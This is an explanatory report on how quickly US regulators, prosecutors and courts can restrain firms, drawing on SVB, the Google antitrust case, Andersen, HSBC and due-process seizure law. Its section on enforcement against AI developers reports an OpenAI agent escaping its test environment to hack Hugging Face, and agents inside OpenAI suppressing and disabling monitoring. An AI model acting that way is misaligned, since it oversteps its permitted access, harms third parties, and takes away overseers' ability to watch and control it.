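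The FDIC normally has to deal with a failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. The law makes an exception when following that rule would endanger the wider banking system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's Board must recommend using this "systemic risk exception", and the Treasury secretary must then approve it after consulting the president.

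All of them agreed by Sunday evening, and the decision was reported at 6:41 p.m. in New York (Lichtenberg, *‘Systemic risk exception’ invoked to fully protect all Silicon Valley Bank depositors*, 2023). The agencies promised depositors all their money from Monday morning and said taxpayers would bear none of the losses (announcement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement*, 2023). They gave the same protection to depositors at Signature Bank in New York, which also failed that weekend. The FDIC then moved SVB's business into a temporary "bridge bank" (Sidley, *Federal Banking Regulators Announce Full Deposit Insurance Coverage of Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023). By May it estimated that SVB's failure would cost the insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

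On Sunday the Fed also used its emergency lending power to announce a new lending programme for other banks. It offered loans of up to a year against government and mortgage bonds, counted at face value even if their market price had fallen. Banks with losses like SVB's could therefore get cash for their depositors without selling bonds at a loss.

The rescue covered only the depositors. SVB's senior managers lost their jobs, its shareholders lost their investment, and its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 17 March. The closure took effect one day after the run began and was a much harsher restraint than the draft memorandum, which would have left the managers in charge and given them 90 days to write plans.

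### What the comparison isolates

In the sixteen months between the six liquidity findings and the run, supervisors did not get SVB to hold enough cash. Once the run began, officials closed the bank within one day and guaranteed its deposits within three.

The earlier delay came from months of discussion among officials, not from resistance by SVB or a court. The memorandum would have needed the bank's signature, but SVB failed before supervisors delivered it. A restraint can therefore be slow before the firm's lawyers have done anything, and faster court cases would not have helped here.

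Supervisors could have imposed stricter requirements on SVB in 2022 and chose not to. This is an example of forbearance, a regulator's choice not to use a power it has. Thin staffing may account for some of what examiners missed before 2021, but by December 2022 the team had 15 full-time employees and years of written warnings, so a lack of evidence, staff or legal power does not explain the delay.

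The comparison is imperfect because officials generally need specific grounds to seize a bank, such as its inability to pay depositors, and they probably had none before the run. The FDIC and the Treasury were also central to events in March but not to the earlier supervision. The case therefore shows that officials were slow to use the milder powers they had, not that they could have closed SVB in 2022.

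In 2021 and 2022, officials had to agree that a profitable bank might get into trouble, and each could reasonably ask to wait for the next examination. By Friday 10 March, after the run, nobody could dispute that SVB had failed. Waiting had also become dangerous, because other banks would open on Monday and their customers might run too. More people had to approve the systemic risk exception than a ratings downgrade, but they did so in a weekend. Speed seems to depend less on how many people must agree than on whether they have a reason to agree immediately.

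### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has drawn a different lesson from SVB than her predecessor, Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review. Barr wanted "a culture that empowers supervisors to act in the face of uncertainty", according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. Bowman said in her July 2026 speech, *Modernizing financial regulation*, that SVB had dozens of open findings and that "more findings do not equal better supervision".

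In October 2025 the Fed published operating principles in which it told supervisors to focus on material financial risks and require banks to fix them early, according to a Bowman speech published by the BIS, an international organisation of central banks. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported in October that the Fed was also dividing bank supervision into five regions and putting one regional leader in charge. The Fed also planned to raise the size thresholds at which banks face tougher standards.

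Some of this should make early action easier. SVB's supervisors wrote far more findings about computer systems than about interest rates, and under the new principles they would have focused more on interest-rate risk, which sank the bank. A regional leader could also reduce the time spent seeking consensus, if that leader can act without waiting for Washington. Higher thresholds would make early action harder. The 2018 increase kept SVB out of the large-bank programme while it was growing fastest, and another could do the same for the next fast-growing bank.

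The emphasis on material financial risk could also make supervisors wait longer. At the end of 2021, SVB's paper losses on the bonds it meant to keep were only about $1.3 billion. The clearest warnings then were about poor management and unrealistic planning, which an examiner looking for material financial risks might have set aside as matters of process. A year later the losses were more than ten times as large, and the new principles would have given supervisors a strong reason to act. The principles probably help supervisors respond to visible losses, but make it harder for them to act on bad management before it causes any.

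## Why lawsuits, prosecutions and break-ups take years

SVB's supervisors lost sixteen months even though the bank's lawyers didn't oppose them. When a firm fights, the government also has to persuade a judge, first that the firm broke the law and then that a particular order is the right response. The Google search case shows how long each step can take, because the court record gives dates for nearly every one.

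### United States v. Google, stage by stage

Google paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make it the only default search engine on their products. Few users change the default, so the payments, which totaled $26.3 billion in 2021, brought Google a huge number of searches and the data from them. The government argued that these contracts denied rivals the data they needed to improve. US law lets a company keep a monopoly it won with a better product, but forbids it to protect that monopoly by shutting rivals out.

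The dates below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | mid-2019 to October 2020 | 16 |
| Exchange of evidence | October 2020 to June 2022 | 20 |
| Motions and trial preparation | June 2022 to September 2023 | 15 |
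| Trial | September to November 2023 | 2 |
| Closing arguments and liability ruling | November 2023 to August 2024 | 9 |
| Remedies hearing and ruling | August 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Wording of the judgment | September to December 2025 | 3 |
| Appeal | January 2026 onwards | 11 so far |

The trial took only two of the 78 months between the start of the investigation and the judgment. Nearly three years passed between the complaint and the first day of trial, and more than half of that time went to discovery, the stage in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. This is slow work in a case of this size. At trial, the court heard 48 witnesses in person, received earlier testimony from another 40, and admitted 4,598 exhibits.

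After discovery, Google asked the judge, Amit Mehta, to rule in its favour without a trial. In 2023 he threw out several claims, including one about voice assistants and one about Google's treatment of specialised search sites such as Expedia. That narrowed the trial, but both sides had already gathered evidence on the claims he threw out.

Mehta had also agreed, at the parties' request, to decide first whether Google had broken the law and only later what to do about it. Splitting a case this way saves effort if the defendant wins, but Google lost, so the court and the parties had to repeat much of the process. The parties exchanged evidence for about six more months, the court heard from nearly 50 witnesses over three weeks, and Mehta wrote a second opinion of more than 200 pages. The parties then argued for three months about the wording of the judgment.

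The market had changed by then. Nobody at the 2023 trial testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. Seventeen months after the trial ended, the first witness at the remedies hearing put it at the centre of the case. Mehta had to write rules for chatbots in a lawsuit about search contracts, and he said that predicting the future is "not exactly a judge's forte".

Some of Google's rivals closed before the court ruled. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, could answer 60 percent of queries with its own technology but could not get good placement on phones and browsers. It shut down within four years of its launch, and the case has now been in court for longer than that.

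The lawsuit had some effect before the judgment. Google told the court that it had already removed the offending terms from its contracts, so those changes probably came some months before December 2025. A firm that expects to lose may change its behaviour early, but it decides how much to change. Mehta thought Google's proposals were a good start but did not go far enough.

Google filed its appeal on 16 January 2026 (Mulholland, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, 2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Oral argument will take place on 9 December at the earliest, so the appeals court is unlikely to rule within a year, as it usually does.

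### What the government asked for and what it got

The plaintiffs wanted a structural remedy, meaning a court order that changes what a firm owns, and a long list of rules for Google's conduct. Google offered little more than a three-year ban on exclusive contracts. Mehta ruled on the main requests as follows.

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive contracts | Granted, with a one-year limit on default deals |
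| Immediate sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Sale of the Android operating system if competition had not recovered after five years | Refused |
| Ban on nearly all payments for search placement | Refused for now |
| Sharing of search data with rivals | Granted in a narrower form |
| Supply of search results and text ads to rivals | Granted for five years |
| Screens that ask users to choose a search engine | Refused |
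| Judgment lasting up to ten years | Six years |

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) describes a ruling that requires Google to change its behavior but not to sell anything.

The argument for selling Chrome was that a new owner could offer its default search setting to a rival of Google. Chrome is the most popular browser in the United States, it uses Google search unless the user changes the setting, and about 20 percent of American searches go through that default. Mehta accepted that a court may sometimes order a firm to sell something it acquired lawfully, but he called the sale a poor fit for this case.

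His most important reason was that, after two trials, he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to its illegal conduct to justify a forced sale. In his court, a structural remedy requires stronger proof that the illegal conduct created or preserved the monopoly. He found that Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its dominance, but so had its better search results, steady innovation and well-known brand. Requiring this stronger proof favours firms with good products, because some of their success will always have lawful causes.

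The sale of Chrome would also have reached well beyond the violation. Google had not broken the law by owning Chrome, and the plaintiffs had not shown that milder remedies would fail. The case concerned the American market, but more than 80 percent of Chrome's monthly users live outside the United States.

Chrome would also have been hard to separate from the rest of Google, because it relies on Google's systems for sign-in, storage, security and updates. Mehta doubted that a buyer could reproduce them without making the browser worse, and he expected the process to be "incredibly messy and highly risky". The likely benefit was modest, since the plaintiffs' own economist estimated that a sale would move about 7 percent of the market to rivals.

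The U.S. Department of Justice says in a footnote to its brief that it is not appealing Judge Mehta's refusal to make Google sell Chrome. Its cross-appeal concerns only his refusal to ban payments for default placement. Mehta recognised that Google could go on outbidding everyone for that placement, but he feared that a ban would hurt phone makers, carriers and browser developers that depend on the money. The department argues that he should have restored competition first and considered harm to Google's partners only when choosing between remedies that would work.

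A federal judge in Virginia has since also declined to split off another part of Google, its advertising placement technology, and ordered changes in the company's conduct instead, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. The government filed that case in 2023. It has left open the possibility of an appeal, Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports.

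### Break-ups in earlier monopoly cases

Four other large cases show how seldom the government reaches a structural remedy and how long it takes to find out.

| Firm | Complaint | Outcome | Break-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | The government dropped the case in January 1982 | No |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Settlement in January 1982, in effect from January 1984 | Yes, by agreement |
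| Microsoft | May 1998 | Break-up order in June 2000, overturned in June 2001; court approved a settlement in November 2002 | Ordered but never carried out |
| Meta | December 2020 | Meta won at trial in November 2025; the government appealed | No |

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network when the Justice Department sued it. The trial did not begin until 1981. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the government agreed to lift an older court order that had kept AT&T out of the computer business. Separating the companies took two more years, so the most famous break-up of the past half century took effect nine years after the complaint, even though AT&T had agreed to it.

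The government dropped its case against IBM on the same day it announced the AT&T settlement. The IBM trial had been running since 1975. William Baxter, then head of the Antitrust Division, concluded that the case had no merit, so thirteen years of litigation ended without a remedy.

Microsoft's case moved much faster. The trial began five months after the complaint, and the judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ordered the company's break-up about twenty months after that. But he had not held a hearing to take evidence on the remedy, and he had given interviews to reporters about the case. The appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the break-up, and the Justice Department then stopped asking for one. The same appeals court reviews Mehta's rulings, and he relied heavily on its Microsoft decision. The overturning of Jackson's order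 probably helps explain why Mehta spent thirteen months on remedies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for competition law with the Justice Department, wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta had acquired both, which should have made a forced sale easier to justify, because the Supreme Court has called it a natural remedy for an illegal purchase. In 1961 the court required the chemical company du Pont to sell its entire stake in General Motors, but that order came four years after the court had found the purchase illegal.

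The FTC's case against Meta never reached the remedy stage. The judge dismissed the first complaint in 2021 for lack of detail, and the trial on the revised complaint began only in 2025. By then TikTok had become a major competitor. The judge ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the case, not just in the past, and that it had failed to do so. Delay can therefore decide a case, because the market may change substantially during the five years it can take to reach a verdict.

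AT&T's was the only break-up in these four cases, or in six if both Google cases are included, and the company had agreed to it. Six prominent cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they all suggest that a break-up is a poor way to stop something urgent, since even a willing firm needs time to divide its staff, systems and contracts.

### How long ordinary cases take

Google's case took 35 months to reach trial, close to the recent median of around three years for civil cases tried in federal court, according to the courts' statistics. Most lawsuits end before trial because the parties settle or a judge dismisses the claim, and the typical civil case is over within about a year. A firm that can afford a trial and has a lot to lose is therefore choosing the slower option, but going to trial is slow for ordinary defendants too.

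The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, reported around 2020 that it took about two years on average to go from opening an investigation to filing a case, and closer to three years for cases about false accounts. Many firms settle on the day the SEC files, so the restraint on them begins then, but for firms that fight, filing only starts the court case.

Merger reviews are quicker. Major US merger investigations have lasted a little under a year on average in recent years, according to the law firm Dechert, which tracks them. Delay in these cases mostly hurts the firms and can help the government. The firms generally cannot complete a large merger while officials are reviewing it, and some abandon the deal because they cannot wait any longer. In a monopoly case, delay can help the defendant, because it carries on as before until it loses.

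These figures measure different things, and none of them covers investigations that officials should have opened but didn't. But they do show that long delays also occur in cases against less famous defendants. Restraining a firm through the ordinary legal process usually takes months at best, and often years.

### Arthur Andersen, convicted within months

Criminal cases can go much faster. Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. The next month its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, disclosed that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. In March, prosecutors announced an indictment of Andersen for obstructing the SEC's investigation. The trial started in May, and a jury convicted the firm on 15 June, about five months after the disclosure.

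Prosecutors charged Andersen with a single crime, destroying documents, and did not have to prove that it had helped falsify Enron's accounts. The firm had already admitted that the shredding took place, and the partner in charge of the Enron audit pleaded guilty and testified. Andersen also wanted an early trial because it was losing clients every week. Google could keep earning from its contracts while it waited, so it had much less reason to hurry.

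The indictment did most of the damage to Andersen before the jury heard any evidence. Companies hire an auditor partly so that investors will trust their accounts, and an auditor facing criminal charges does little to reassure investors, so hundreds of clients left. A conviction also threatened Andersen's right to audit public companies, and the firm gave up that work by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

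In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case later that year. The prosecution had restrained the firm within weeks but took nearly four years to resolve, and by then Andersen had no accounting business left to save.

Andersen might have failed even without the March indictment, because clients had already started leaving and it faced huge lawsuits over Enron and other audits. But many prosecutors and defence lawyers concluded that charging a large firm could destroy it. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the lawyer Gabriel Markoff examined publicly traded companies convicted in the United States between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction.

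Markoff's finding is good evidence that most large firms can survive a conviction, but weaker evidence about the most fragile ones. His sample did not include Andersen, because it was a partnership, and prosecutors may have avoided convicting firms they thought would collapse. Firms that depend on daily trust, such as auditors and banks, are probably at greater risk than a manufacturer with factories and patents.

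### HSBC and the fear of a rescue

After Andersen, prosecutors turned more often to deferred prosecution agreements, which put a criminal charge on hold, usually for two to five years. To avoid a conviction, the firm admits to a statement of facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms, often under an outside monitor whom it pays. The government doesn't have to prove its case unless the firm breaks its promises, in which case prosecutors can go to trial and use the firm's admissions against it.

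HSBC, a British bank with more than $2 trillion in assets, signed a deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012. It admitted failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, had moved at least $881 million through its American bank. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion and accept a monitor for five years. Prosecutors did not charge any of its executives.

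*Too Big to Jail*, a 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found from internal Treasury records that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting HSBC, but senior officials did not follow the advice. In September 2012 George Osborne, the British finance minister, had written to Fed chairman Ben Bernanke, copying Treasury secretary Timothy Geithner, to warn that charges could endanger financial stability. British regulators raised similar concerns.

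The staff belonged to the party opposing the administration they were criticising, and the records do not prove that the British warnings decided the outcome. But Eric Holder, the attorney general, voiced the general worry publicly in March 2013, when he told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might harm the national or even the world economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute.

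The fear had some basis, because many big investors have rules against dealing with convicted firms, and a money-laundering conviction could also have led regulators to consider revoking HSBC's American banking licence. If its lenders had pulled their money, as Bear Stearns' lenders did in 2008, the governments prosecuting and supervising HSBC might have had to rescue it within days. Prosecutors cannot be sure that withdrawing a charge would stop that chain of events.

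This prospect can slow efforts to restrain the firm. Prosecutors have to consult central bankers and bank regulators, sometimes in more than one country, and each can ask for more time or analysis. Regulators may want to arrange waivers and emergency funding before anyone announces a charge. The firm's lawyers know this and can hold out for a softer settlement. Officials who would have to rescue the firm therefore gain an informal say over whether other officials may restrain it, although no statute gives them a veto.

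In HSBC's case, the fear seems to have weakened the restraint more than it delayed it. The bank signed the agreement three months after Osborne's letter. Much of the earlier delay had other causes. The misconduct went back to the mid-2000s, and regulators had formally ordered HSBC to fix its controls in 2010. The agreement was relatively quick because HSBC consented to it, just as AIG consented to its loan. Consent speeds up restraints as well as rescues, but to get it the government has to offer terms that the firm prefers to fighting the case.

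Judges have little power over that bargain. The judge who received the HSBC agreement claimed authority to supervise how the parties carried it out, but an appeals court ruled against him in 2017. Prosecutors dropped the charge that December, when the five-year agreement expired.

Two later cases suggest that officials overestimated the danger, or at least that they could reduce it. In 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade taxes, and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions. Prosecutors had spoken to regulators beforehand to make sure the banks would keep their licences, and neither plea set off a run. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, but for other reasons, and the Swiss government arranged its sale to a rival over a weekend. A government can therefore convict a large bank if it prepares for the consequences. Those preparations take time, and the delay is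 reasonable when the crime is over but a serious problem when the firm is still causing harm.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the first enforcement actions

Enforcement against AI developers started quickly but has so far followed the slow route. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

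Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that harms or endangers the community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta began investigating after the attack and now says it was entirely foreseeable.

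California filed suit 118 days after the announcement, whereas the Google search case took 16 months of investigation before filing. OpenAI made a quick filing easier by reporting the incident itself and publishing technical accounts of it. Bonta could also cite the company's later disclosures, including one from October that AI agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. Investigators of a secret power grab would presumably start with far less evidence.

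OpenAI says that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone quotes a company spokesperson listing changes OpenAI had already made, including stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI decided for itself how far these changes should go, as Google did with its revised contracts.

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, before Bonta filed his suit. It alleged that they released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state. Florida's complaint is mainly about harm to users, including children, while California's is about models that attack third parties.

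The federal inquiry is at an earlier stage. The FTC, which also enforces consumer protection law, opened it in the summer of 2026. By mid-October it had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*; CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In the latest reported step, on 26 October, it demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

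A demand for documents or testimony makes a company hand over information, but does not stop it from training or using a model. To stop a company against its will, the FTC would normally have to bring a case and win an order. If the FTC investigated for as long as the SEC usually does, it would file in the summer of 2028. California is further along, but filing a lawsuit does not bind OpenAI either. Unless the company settles or a judge grants a preliminary injunction, it can keep developing more capable models while the state prepares for trial.

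## When the state may act first and hold the hearing later

The US government can sometimes restrain a firm before a trial. Under some laws, officials can destroy a company's goods, stop its work or take it over before the company gets a hearing. Judges can also issue orders binding a company within days of a request. These restraints take effect about as fast as a rescue, even if the dispute over them lasts for years.

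### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Due process usually requires officials to tell an owner what they plan to do and hear any objections before they act. Companies have this right too, and it covers even short seizures. In *Fuentes v. Shevin*, a 1972 case about a repossessed stove and stereo, the Supreme Court refused to treat a three-day loss differently in principle from a fifty-day one.

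A loan to a firm such as AIG triggers neither duty, because the firm has agreed to it. Taxpayers and competitors may dislike a rescue, but it does not normally take property from them.

How much process a restraint requires depends on the circumstances. The leading test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability payments. A state agency wrote to a man named Eldridge that his disability seemed to have ended, invited him to respond, and then stopped his benefits. He argued that he should have had a full hearing first. The opinion, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), tells judges to weigh three factors:

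- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much a further safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the further safeguard

Eldridge lost because the justices reasoned that disability payments do not depend on financial need and that a hearing would add little when medical reports settle most cases. They ruled this way even though people who appealed waited more than a year for a decision. The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Reviewers had reversed 58.6 percent of one group of appealed decisions, but only 3.3 percent of decisions overall.

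Eldridge had received a warning and a chance to reply in writing, so his case does not give officials general permission to act without warning. But it did make the timing of a hearing depend largely on weighing the burden of holding it earlier against the risk of error.

### Acting before a hearing

Courts had allowed officials to act without warning long before *Mathews*. In October 1906, Chicago's health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse, saying the poultry had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to destroy such food immediately. The company refused, arguing that the poultry was wholesome and would keep for three months, so there was plenty of time for a hearing.

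The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). It reasoned that somebody would have had to guard the barrels of food during a hearing, and the guard might have failed. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. The company objected that the evidence would be gone by then, and the opinion never really solves that problem.

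The inspectors had also shut down the company's whole business until it gave up the poultry. The justices called this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point. The ordinance let officials destroy bad food but not close a warehouse that held about $2 million of other goods.

Officials can take over an entire firm if a law provides for it. On 20 May 1946 a federal agency seized the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without notice. According to Barrett (2020) in *Ex parte Fahey (1947)*, the agency considered the association's managers unfit and appointed a conservator, an official who runs a troubled institution, who took possession at once. The agency's charges included falsified records and a director's removal of a $50,000 cheque during an inspection. Shareholders accused the officials of acting out of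 malice.

A lower court removed the conservator, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). Justice Robert Jackson wrote that seizing a bank before a hearing was "a drastic procedure" but a customary one, because a bank cannot keep its credit while officials investigate it in public. He added that the association could not keep its federal charter and challenge the rules that came with it. By accepting the charter, the association had in effect consented to the seizure years earlier. AI developers have no comparable federal charter.

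The seizure took effect in less than a day, but the shareholders kept suing. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear a later stage of the dispute in *Mallonee v. Fahey* (1954), almost eight years after the seizure.

*Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* involved a person instead of a firm: James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank. In the autumn of 1986 the FDIC tried to remove him under the ordinary procedure, which required a hearing first. The hearings were extensive, but the judge withdrew before deciding and they were never finished. In December a grand jury (a panel of citizens that decides whether evidence justifies criminal charges) indicted Mallen for making false statements to the FDIC. A different law let the agency suspend an indicted bank officer immediately, and it suspended Mallen 41 days after the indictment.

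According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), that law originally provided no hearing before or after a suspension. A court found this unconstitutional in 1976, so Congress added a right to a hearing afterwards, with a decision within 90 days of the officer's request. The justices unanimously upheld the new version. They thought that a mistaken suspension was unlikely because a grand jury had already examined the evidence, and that a hasty decision could harm both the public and the officer.

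The state can also stop industrial work before holding a hearing. In 1972 a dam holding back coal-mine waste collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people. Congress later told federal officials to halt surface mining immediately if it broke the rules and put the public in immediate danger or threatened serious, imminent environmental harm. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A lower court had wanted the government to answer within 24 hours, but the justices found no evidence that it could respond that quickly.

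| Case | Action | Reason for haste | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Storage (1908) | Destroying food | People might eat it | Lawsuit in which officials had to justify themselves |
| Fahey (1947) | Taking over a savings association | It could lose its credit during an investigation | Hearing before the agency |
| Hodel (1981) | Stopping a mine | Danger to the public or the environment | Answer within five days, then a fuller hearing and court review |
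| Mallen (1988) | Suspending a bank officer | Threat to depositors or public confidence | Decision within 90 days of a request |

### The shared conditions

In *Fuentes*, the U.S. Supreme Court drew three conditions from earlier cases. The seizure must serve an important public interest, there must be a special need for speed, and a government official must decide, under a narrowly drawn law, that the seizure is necessary. Seizures to collect taxes, supply a war, contain a bank failure or remove dangerous food and drugs had met these conditions. Saving the cost of a hearing does not justify skipping it.

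The later cases also require that officials have some assurance that their action has a basis, such as Mallen's indictment, and that the owner get a real chance to contest it afterwards. The decision can still be slow. Mallen could have waited three months for one, which would be a long time for a firm that loses customers every day.

An attempted power grab would easily meet the public-interest and urgency conditions. Evidence would be harder to get, since the plotters would hide it and no grand jury would have examined the case. The narrowly drawn law might not exist, and proposed AI shutdown powers are meant to fill that gap.

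A new law would also lack the history that helped the government in *Fahey*, where Jackson relied on banking's long record of close supervision. But Congress had passed the mining law only four years before *Hodel*, and the justices upheld it because it defined the dangers specifically. Legislators could therefore subject a new industry to this kind of restraint if they defined the emergency carefully.

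### Fast orders from a court

The government can also ask a judge to restrain a firm before trial. The fastest tool is a temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can issue without hearing from the firm if sworn facts show that serious harm would happen before the firm could respond. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the firm but can last until the end of the case.

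A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must normally show four things, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) sets out:

- The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
- The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships favours the plaintiff.
- The order is in the public interest.

Harm is irreparable if no later remedy, usually money, would make up for it, according to *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* (2017), a law review comment. A preliminary injunction preserves the court's ability to give a meaningful judgment, because a judge who rules for the plaintiff after three years can do little if the damage is already complete.

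The US Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* shows how demanding the test can be. Environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, fearing it would injure whales and other marine mammals. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without one documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. The justices held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm the groups alleged.

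Government agencies have to meet much the same test unless Congress has given them an easier one. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court required the federal labour agency to satisfy all four parts, although some lower courts had been more lenient. The Federal Trade Commission can get an injunction against a merger more easily, because Congress does not require it to prove irreparable harm.

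Mallen's case shows how fast a judge can act, though here he ruled against the government. Mallen asked for an order on 6 February 1987, and both sides argued the matter four days later (O'Brien 1987, *Mallen v. Federal Deposit Insurance*). On 17 February the judge blocked the suspension. The Supreme Court reversed him more than fifteen months later. Mallen was convicted in the meantime, and in May 1987 another preliminary injunction barred him from the bank, so the first order protected him from the FDIC's suspension for about three months.

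A firm facing a sudden restraint can use the same tool. Even if officials act within a day, a judge may suspend their action within two weeks. Fast courts can therefore help whichever side makes the better case early.

### The steel seizure of 1952

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike over pay, and Truman said that a shortage of steel would endanger American troops. The order took effect around midnight, and the companies' own managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf.

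The companies went to court immediately. A judge refused them a temporary restraining order on 9 April. Another judge granted a preliminary injunction three weeks later, but an appeals court suspended it the next day. The Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the appeals court to decide it, heard argument on 12 and 13 May, and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June. He returned the mills at once, and the workers then went on strike for about seven weeks.

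Truman lost because he lacked the authority to seize the mills, not because the companies had received no hearing first. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that this authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize firms in labour disputes and had decided against it. Two laws did allow the government to take property, but Truman had not met their conditions. His lawyers called the procedure in one of them too cumbersome and slow for the crisis.

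A hearing on 7 April would not have cured this defect, because a hearing cannot give officials a power they lack by law. The Court would probably have upheld the seizure even without a prior hearing if a law had authorised it, since it had allowed wartime seizures before. Jackson voted against Truman, although he had written the opinion upholding the Long Beach takeover. The officials in that 1946 takeover had acted under a law that let them appoint a conservator.

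Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case is now the usual guide to presidential power. He thought that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would therefore look first for a statute that allowed it. Without one, the seizure might still last for weeks, as Truman's did, but the firm would have a strong argument that a judge should end it.

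The steel case also moved unusually fast for a major dispute, with only 55 days between the seizure and the final ruling. The main question was one of law, so the judges did not need the long discovery that the Google search case required. A dispute over whether a secret power grab was under way would depend on contested facts, so a final ruling would probably take much longer.

### *Axon* and *Jarkesy*

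Two recent Supreme Court decisions have changed how agencies enforce the law. Some agencies can bring a case before their own administrative judges instead of going to court. The Federal Trade Commission did this in 2020 to challenge a merger by Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Axon argued that the agency's whole procedure was unconstitutional, partly because the law made it too hard for the president to remove the agency's judges.

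In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let Axon take its constitutional challenge to the agency's procedure straight to a federal court. The government had argued that Axon must go through the agency's proceeding first and then appeal. The Court did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional, and a firm that files such a challenge still has to persuade a judge to pause the agency's case. But a pause can be very valuable to the firm. An appeals court had halted the proceeding against Axon in 2020, and the agency dropped it in October 2023.

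The SEC used its own judges to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks such a fine. The SEC must therefore bring contested cases of this kind in federal court.

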